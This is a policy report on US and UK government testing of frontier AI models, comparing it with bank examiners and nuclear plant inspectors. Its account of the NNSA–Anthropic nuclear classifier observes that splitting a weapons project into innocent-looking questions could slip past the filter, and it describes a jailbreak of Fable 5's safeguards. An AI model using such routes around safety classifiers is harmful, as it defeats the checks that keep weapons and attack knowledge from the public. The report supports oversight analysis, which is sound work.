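The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes advice on how to test models. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do.

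*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that in September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as the industry's main contact for testing, but now uses "SI" in place of "AI".

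The White House also became more closely involved with the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

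Supporters of the change think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it could use. Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings that embarrass a favoured company or the administration. The end of public reporting makes this fear harder to dismiss, because an official could now alter a finding without anyone outside knowing that the original existed. If the centre still published a result for every major model, readers would notice a missing report or a sudden change in tone.

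### Whether the Americans must test first

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives the more practical reason that officials wanted to ensure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

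The companies complied. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that neither company objected and that Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

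The practical reason for leaving out UK AISI is partly convincing. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government software, each additional organisation with early access increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and UK AISI had tested American models for two years. It also has several times the American centre's budget, so leaving it out would remove much of the expert testing that a model receives before release.

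Testing in sequence is also slower. If American agencies use their full 30 days and the British then need three weeks, the company must delay its launch or release the model before the British have finished. If both teams start together, they can finish within the 30 days and check each other's results. The United States could address its security concern by withholding only the few models that raise it, or by asking UK AISI to use the same secure facilities.

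The administration soon relented. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

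Britain's access to unreleased models had depended on the goodwill of both the companies and the American government. An informal request from the American government interrupted that access for about two weeks, and Britain had no law it could use to insist on it. A British statute could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would be much harder to enforce for a model that an American company had not yet released anywhere.

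### What governments could publish

Some secrecy about tests is necessary. A published hacking test may include working attack methods, and criminals can use detailed results to choose which model to steal or jailbreak. Publication can also spoil a test, because a model trained on the questions, either deliberately or because they appear in text from the internet, may score well without being more capable. Companies would probably also share less with governments, especially model versions without safeguards, if they expected an unflattering report just before a launch.

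These reasons apply to test questions, detailed results and commercial secrets, but they are much less convincing for the rules of the process. Attackers gain little from knowing who may review a model, how long the review lasts or how a company can appeal. The government could publish these rules while keeping the test questions secret, much as a school can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping its exam questions secret.

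Outsiders can't tell whether the testing is adequate without seeing the rules and at least a summary of the results. The public record would look the same whether officials spent a month or an afternoon attacking each model. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, analyse the data and share it with the public. The comparison has limits, since AI test results could help someone build a weapon and crash data could not. But it explains why people are more likely to trust a published safety rating than a private assurance.

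Secrecy also gives officials room for favouritism. Early access to a very capable model is commercially valuable, and the government helps choose who gets it. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner just before an election but leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this. Publishing the list of partners would make such a choice much riskier for officials, though a bank or power company might worry that being named would attract thieves.

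UK AISI has taken a middle course that seems workable. Its trends report gave ranges and comparisons across many models, and its account of Mythos included a success rate and the test's main limitation but left out instructions an attacker could use. The American government could publish a similar summary a few months after each release, when the results are much less commercially sensitive. It could also give the full results to congressional committees or cleared outside experts, who could tell the public whether the tests were thorough.

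### What voluntary access leaves out

Voluntary testing started quickly because it needed no new law. Officials and companies can change the terms as models improve, and a cooperative developer will explain how its model works as well as hand it over. However, the Congressional Research Service sees three ways that review could miss dangerous models: a major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems creates a target for hackers, so covering more models would also make a breach more harmful.

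Developers of less capable models will probably be left out, according to Axios. That seems reasonable if officials have limited time, but they need some way to notice when a smaller company catches up. The leaked definition is little help. Axios reported in September that companies still had no answer to basic questions, such as how to define a covered model and who would review it. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies, but a developer will only ask if it suspects that its model might.

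The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI can therefore test them after release without the developer's permission, but by then the developer cannot withdraw them, because copies may already be on thousands of computers. Open models arguably need testing before release more than closed ones do, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter or switch it off later. The exemption protects researchers and small companies that rely on open models, but a review limited to the few most capable open models would affect hardly any of these users.

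Legislation could close some of these gaps. The European Commission can already evaluate models itself, and bills in Congress would make testing compulsory for some American models. A legal duty would stop developers from refusing, but it would not by itself give the government enough testers, and a developer that resented the duty might supply the model without the explanations that make testing useful.

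Even compulsory testing before release would miss models that a company never releases. The order's 30 days count back from the date when a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners, and there is no such date if the developer keeps the model for its own staff. OpenAI could therefore have followed the order without offering government testers the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

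## Joint work with nuclear and intelligence agencies

Outside experts can judge most of what a model writes about chemistry or computer security, but answers about nuclear weapons are harder to judge because governments keep the important details secret. American law treats the design of a nuclear weapon as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. A developer's staff could ask a model how to build a warhead and not know whether the answer was right. Hiring a former weapons scientist would not help much, since that person could not lawfully explain the mistakes to colleagues who lack a security clearance. Government scientists know the right answers, but only the developer has the model, so the two sides have to work through people with clearances, on computers approved for classified information.

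### A filter for nuclear conversations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, its staff began testing whether attacks could make Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After about a year of such tests, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier as a defence. This separate AI system labels conversations as concerning or harmless, much as a spam filter labels email.

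Each side had information it could not hand over. NNSA had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got around this:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's team to use it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
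3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct, so the missed weapons prompts were 3.8 percent of all prompts. Since they were also 5.2 percent of the weapons prompts, weapons prompts must have made up about 73 percent of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). Among real users, however, almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has a harmless reason.

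The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 artificial prompts. If the test used 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one in every 100 harmless conversations would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting all 80 right.

Suppose users hold a million conversations on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are attempts to build a weapon. A classifier with that error rate would catch about 95 of the attempts but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

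The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic, flagging some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. But someone who split a weapons project into innocent-looking questions would be harder to catch, and the published figures don't measure how well the classifier detects this.

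The project went further than government testing because officials helped build part of the company's product. On the five-step scale, it added a little joint development to the third step. It suited both sides, since Anthropic loses very few customers by refusing to help with warheads. Anthropic also offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The same approach would be harder to use for hacking, because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

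### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which tried to coordinate this kind of work across the government. It made the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the industry's main contact for testing. Agencies with relevant secrets would run the classified tests, with NNSA covering nuclear dangers and the NSA covering cyberattacks. A month later the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, which brought in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. This arrangement let a developer deal with one civilian office while the agencies compared results among themselves.

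President Trump rescinded that memorandum on June 5, 2026 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to get the most advanced models to military and intelligence staff "without delay" but does not require developers to report anything.

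Joint work gives the government more to offer companies in return for information. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect AI systems from foreign hackers, and has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSPM-11 gave the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until October 3 to form partnerships through this centre with companies that wanted them. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack models together with company staff, help vet employees, improve security at data centres, and take part in research that companies cannot do alone.

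A developer can notice that thousands of accounts are copying its model's answers, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know who controls those accounts. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American models this way on an industrial scale, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. CISA's automated feed offered little of this kind of help, and companies received much the same data from it whether or not they contributed.

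The memorandum is stricter with companies that sell to the government. Agencies must make sure that no supplier can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, weaken or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Another clause, which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients about, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year, for example to keep testing a model or exchanging threat intelligence. If a company lost its sales to an agency, their joint security work could therefore continue only if the agency chose to allow it.

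### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography show how sharing with an intelligence agency works when the information is too dangerous to publish. Google also took part in the private talks with the government, to a lesser extent, according to VandeHei. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. The public then learned of it in stages:

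| Date | Who spoke | What they disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | American companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" | The companies' names, the affected systems and the nature of the discoveries |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new and valid, and the centre had heard of it from its American partner | The affected systems and the discoverer |
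| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their researchers had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government | Their methods and the exact dates of discovery |

The first announcement caused confusion because Anthropic had published papers two days earlier about a different kind of cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the agencies were referring to those papers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had also circulated for two weeks before the papers came out, including false claims that a common form of encryption had been broken. British officials cleared up part of the confusion on December 3 by explaining that the new threat was unrelated to the papers.

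*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain received its information from the American government through classified channels. The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that questions about who made the discovery were "for NSA". Less than three months earlier, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute. The United States still warned Britain through their old intelligence partnership, though neither government has said when. A country without such a partner may have learned of the threat from the news.

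The companies say they told the US government "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this while the discovery dates are secret. By contrast, the published dates of the 2026 agent incidents allow at least a rough calculation. If VandeHei is right that the talks began in the summer, the public warning came between ten weeks and five months later.

There was good reason for the delay, because publishing the method now would give attackers years to use it. No single company could patch these weaknesses, which, as Anthropic explains, lie in the underlying mathematics and affect every product that uses it. Replacing that mathematics takes a long time even for rich companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move to newer standards forward by several years and still expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its most important systems remains the end of 2030.

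Defenders can also act without knowing the details, because the remedy is to adopt the new standards. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that backed this advice on the day of the warning, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. But secrecy makes it harder to decide what to fix first. For example, a hospital that can afford to replace the encryption on only one system this year cannot tell whether its patient records or its staff logins are more exposed. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt once they have the means, so secrets sent during the months of silence may also be read later.

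Independent cryptographers also have difficulty testing the agencies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Before Anthropic published its other cryptography papers, it showed the results to a panel of outside specialists as well as the government. A similar panel with security clearances could examine the withheld findings and publish only its verdict. The panel would be especially useful because the NSA, which helped decide what to reveal, also breaks codes as part of its work.

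According to Barrett, the NSA disputes that officials asked for a pause in this research. If they did, VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies would probably resist a long pause, whatever officials asked for in private.

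### Customer, tester and enforcer

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also buys AI models. Early in 2026, the department demanded more access to Claude than Anthropic would give. The company objected to contract language that would have let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that the department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits how military agencies and defence contractors can use its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused in early June to change the label, and a federal court case over the label was still open that month.

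On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. Lutnick wrote that he feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models and that attackers could use them against computer networks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Because the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

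In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic believed it exposed minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. The company added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

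Two weeks after the order, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the same department banned the models, tested the safeguards and decided when the models could return.

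It is unclear whether the Pentagon dispute influenced the order. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the ban a major escalation of the company's fight with the administration. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the earlier dispute had shown signs of easing. Officials may have been worried only about the jailbreak. But Anthropic had just refused the terms the government wanted as a customer, so any enforcement action against the company was going to look like retaliation.

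This mixture of roles could make developers less candid. Suppose a company's engineers find, a week before launch, that a new jailbreak works in 2 percent of attempts. Government testers could help fix it. But after the events of June, the company's lawyers would also ask whether the finding could lead to a ban, or reach the officials negotiating its next military contract. The engineers might mention the problem by telephone and leave it out of the report, or the company might look less hard for such problems.

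So far, the public evidence does not show that developers have begun sharing less. When its models returned, Anthropic promised more testing before release and more information sharing with the government. It also reported the cryptography findings, even though these could have given officials a reason to restrict its models again. However, a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days has a strong reason to look cooperative, and outsiders cannot see what it leaves out. The June case is also an imperfect example of a developer being punished for candour, because the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon. A developer might conclude that hiding a weakness is risky when someone else can report it.

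Security agencies can reasonably reply that waiting for a full hearing could do serious harm if a foreign intelligence service can use an American model to find flaws in American networks. The developer earns money from each day the model stays on sale, so it may underestimate the danger. Officials may also have evidence from a spy or an intercepted message that they cannot show the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the risk could be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology.

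Anthropic accepts much of this. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. An emergency order could take effect immediately and expire after ten days unless officials presented their evidence to a judge with a security clearance. In the Fable case, that hearing would have come eight days before the controls ended.

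A law could also keep testers' findings from the officials who negotiate contracts, but let agencies use those findings in an emergency. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already limits how regulators may use the threat data that companies share. Such a barrier would be easier to enforce if the testers worked outside the departments that buy models or restrict their export. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply with the government's wider AI policy.

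### Who oversees classified sharing

Inside the executive branch, agencies mostly oversee themselves. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, and they must report each contract waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Some of its instructions belong in a classified annex. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Like most presidential directives, NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

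Congress can look further because its intelligence committees have access to secret material, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities. It is less clear whether testing an American company's unreleased product counts as an intelligence activity. Other committees oversee NNSA and the Commerce Department, so no single committee would automatically see all of a case involving NSA tests, Commerce export controls and Pentagon contracts.

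A committee could ask for a list of the models that the administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back, stating who made each decision, its legal basis and how long the delay lasted. The administration could also publish yearly totals, as FinCEN does for the confidential reports it receives from banks, without helping attackers.

In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The committee could ask when the centre heard about the cryptography findings and whom it warned. But agencies usually attach conditions to the secrets they share with foreign partners, so British officials might need American permission to answer in full.

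Overseers also need technical experts to help them assess what they read. A legislator with a clearance may be allowed to see a new attack on encryption but be unable to judge whether officials are exaggerating it. NSPM-11 sets out plans for a reserve of outside AI specialists that the executive branch can call on for national security problems. The committees could recruit their own small group of specialists who have clearances and no contracts with the agencies or the developers.

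## Bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise

American banking regulators don't need a bank's agreement to examine it, whereas officials who test an AI model usually see only what its developer has agreed to show them. The regulators assign a team of examiners to each large bank, and at the biggest banks some examiners have permanent desks in the building. These resident examiners are an example of the fourth step on the scale of integration, officials on site. Their work concerns the bank itself, while suspicious activity reports concern its customers.

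### How examiners supervise a large bank

Several agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises many state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

The Federal Reserve says it supervises large banks with dedicated teams that each follow one bank all year. They meet the bank's managers weekly, monthly or quarterly and read the same internal risk reports that the managers read. They also examine single subjects in more depth, such as whether the bank could find enough cash if many customers withdrew their money. In some of these examinations, examiners ask the same questions at several banks to see which one is unusual.

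The team uses what it learns to grade the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on each of six subjects, including capital, management and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand). The bank also gets an overall grade. The largest holding companies, which own the banks, have a separate scale with four grades.

When examiners find a weakness, they issue a formal finding that requires management to fix it. A "matter requiring attention" allows some time, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating, negotiate a written agreement called a memorandum of understanding, or issue a public order enforceable in court. They can also fine the bank or remove its managers.

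Ratings, findings and examiners' letters are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy, and the bank may not show them to investors or journalists without permission. Secrecy makes managers more willing to admit problems, and it keeps a bad rating from starting a panic among depositors. It also means outsiders can rarely judge the examiners. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published material it would normally have kept secret.

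### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so these customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

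The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In November 2021 it could have sold a ten-year bond paying 1.5 percent for roughly its face value of $100. A year later, when new bonds paid about 4 percent, the same bond would have sold for about $81. A bank can ignore such a loss if it holds the bond until it matures, but not if depositors want their cash back before then.

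On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

The Fed's review, published seven weeks later, shows that its supervisors had known about most of the weaknesses. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019. Fifteen of the 31 had been open more than a year, and the oldest dated from June 2019. One "matter requiring immediate attention", about fixing security flaws in the bank's computers, had been open for two years and nine months.

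| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | SVB managed interest rate risk poorly | Commented on it without a formal finding |
| November 2021 | Its plans for large withdrawals had basic flaws | Issued six findings but kept a satisfactory rating |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three findings for immediate attention |
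| August 2022 | These weaknesses remained | Made the first downgrade since 2017 and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Its model of interest rate risk was unreliable | Issued the first finding on the subject and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior Fed officials |
| February 2023 | SVB posed "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's Board |

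After more than seven months of work, the memorandum was still a draft when the bank closed, though the supervisors clearly had the information. Waiting also made the remedy more expensive. An order to sell long-term bonds would have cost the bank little in 2021, but by late 2022 it could have caused the very loss that frightened depositors. The Federal Reserve notes that stricter requirements might not have saved SVB, though they would probably have made it more resilient.

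### Why nobody forced the bank to change

Supervisors found it hard to contradict a recent rating. A new team took over in 2021, when SVB passed $100 billion in assets and became subject to closer supervision. By that autumn the team was considering a "deficient" grade for the bank's governance. It delayed the downgrade until August 2022 because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before.

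Authority was also unclear. The San Francisco Fed, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, supervised SVB and had the formal power to set its ratings. In practice, according to the Federal Reserve, San Francisco's staff sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington, who also graded the San Francisco Fed's work. Enforcement against a bank of SVB's size also needed the Board's approval, and California's regulator had to review the draft memorandum. Reviewers at each of these steps could ask for more evidence.

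Supervisory policy had also shifted. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required it. In 2021, staff dropped a planned agreement on SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

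There is now a dispute over how much of the delay came from policy. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, hired the consulting firm Starling to review the failure again. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the first results, which Bowman presented in September 2026. The review found that staff knew or should have known of the main vulnerabilities by March 2022, but believed it was personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Bowman said that the looser rules for mid-sized banks, which followed a 2018 law, had not caused the delays. She noted that Randal Quarles, the vice chair who introduced them, had stepped down in October 2021.

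That date is not conclusive, because in 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which by its own estimate delayed closer attention to SVB by at least three years. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to rewrite history in favour of deregulation. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already questioned whether the review was a waste of money after at least three earlier government reviews. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the September findings mainly reassessed those reviews and that the Fed did not release the full text.

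The second instalment came at the end of November. It drew on interviews with current and former officials and is easier to reconcile with the 2023 review. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that the instalment blames the division of responsibility between the Board and the Reserve Banks. Even the people who had led supervision disagreed about how much authority the job gave them. CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) adds that the review found that the problems were recurring and not confined to particular officials or policies. Starling expects to finish in early 2027.

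### When examiners come to share the bank's outlook

Examiners who work beside bankers for years may start to see the bank's problems as the bankers do. Economists call this capture, and it can happen without bribery. An examiner may like the bankers, depend on them for explanations, or hope to work for them one day.

The New York Fed found signs of regulatory capture in its own staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to their superiors and to the banks, and who softened their conclusions until everyone could agree. One employee told him they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to be difficult.

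Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says that her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. In one recorded discussion of a deal that an official considered legal but shady, a colleague proposed telling Goldman not to mistake the Fed's questions for criticism, so that the bank would keep disclosing such deals.

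The recordings are stronger evidence that examiners were timid than that Segarra was right about the policy. The New York Fed said it had fired her for her performance, Goldman said it did have conflict policies, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. But the colleague's remark describes a real difficulty, because even examiners with a legal right to every document rely on the bank to tell them which ones matter.

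In a later case, Goldman hired a former New York Fed examiner in 2014, and he obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend who still worked at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid more than $86 million in penalties to state and federal regulators. Federal law requires senior examiners to wait one year after leaving a regulator before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

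The Fed's 2023 review of SVB found no unethical behaviour by the bank's supervisors. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports complaints that the public record still contains too little about conflicts of interest. SVB's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until the day the bank failed. Such directors have no role in supervision, but an examiner preparing a harsh letter would have known who was on the board.

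Studies of many banks give a more favourable picture than these cases. The largest banks in each Fed district get extra attention, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more than a similar bank that ranks lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, uses this difference to compare such banks. Those that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, and grew no more slowly. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that banks took on more debt relative to their capital after the Comptroller's office closed the local field offices they had reported to. If capture had been the main effect of having examiners nearby, moving them away should have made banks safer.

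The usual remedy is to rotate examiners. The Comptroller's office, for example, normally lets one person lead the examination of a large bank for no more than five years. Some evidence for changing supervisors comes from state-chartered banks, which federal and state examiners take turns examining. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks. A bank examined only by the state would have kept a better rating than it deserved, or at least one that federal examiners would dispute.

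SVB's change of examiners in 2021 worked partly like a rotation. Within months the new examiners found six weaknesses in an area their predecessors had rated "strong". But they needed more than a year to learn the bank and get a new rating approved. Rotation can bring in people with fewer loyalties, but it does little for examiners who mainly fear that their superiors will overrule them.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

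In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) issued principles telling its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to "become distracted" by processes, procedures and documentation that pose no such risk (quoted in Simpson Thacher, *Fed issues new principles to significantly shift bank supervisory priorities*, 2025). The Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed similar changes in October. Sweet (2025) reports that the industry praised the Fed's principles, while Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, who had ordered the Fed's 2023 review, criticized them. Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025) describes Barr's objection as a caution against narrowing oversight.

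Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) offers evidence for both sides. Of its 31 open findings, thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security, and only one concerned interest rate risk, specifically the bank's model of that risk. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) summarises Bowman's point that supervisors never required the bank to shorten the maturity of its bonds. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) included a similar complaint, that examination had come to resemble management consulting.

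But SVB hid its financial risk through poor process. When rising interest rates pushed the bank over its risk limit in April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, and the breach disappeared from the model. An examiner who waits for a material loss before objecting to that kind of change will usually object too late.

The Fed also changed its rating system in November 2025, so that a large holding company with one "deficient-1" grade out of three can still count as "well managed". SVB's parent company had that mix of grades when it failed.

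Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent. Since the September findings, examination teams must send the division's leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This is a sensible answer to the SVB problem because it brings doubts to people who can decide, but it will work only if they read the reports and sometimes tell a team to act. The reorganisation is also meant to give regional leaders clearer responsibility, and local examination teams will remain.

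### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They live nearby, walk through the plant without an escort and can check equipment against the operator's logs. They stay at one site for at most seven years.

Nuclear inspectors apply firmer rules than bank examiners do. A reactor's licence specifies which safety equipment must work and how long the operator may run without it. If both emergency generators fail, for example, the operator typically has about two hours to repair one before it must start shutting the reactor down. The commission also grades inspection findings by colour, from green to red, and a published table links the grades to its response. Most inspection reports are public, except those on security, so local residents can read the findings.

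Even so, the commission has been slow to act. In late 2001 its staff prepared an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31 to check for cracks, but then let it run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had driven much of the decision to wait.

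### What examiners at AI companies would need

Several current plans would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would start without three things that bank examiners already have.

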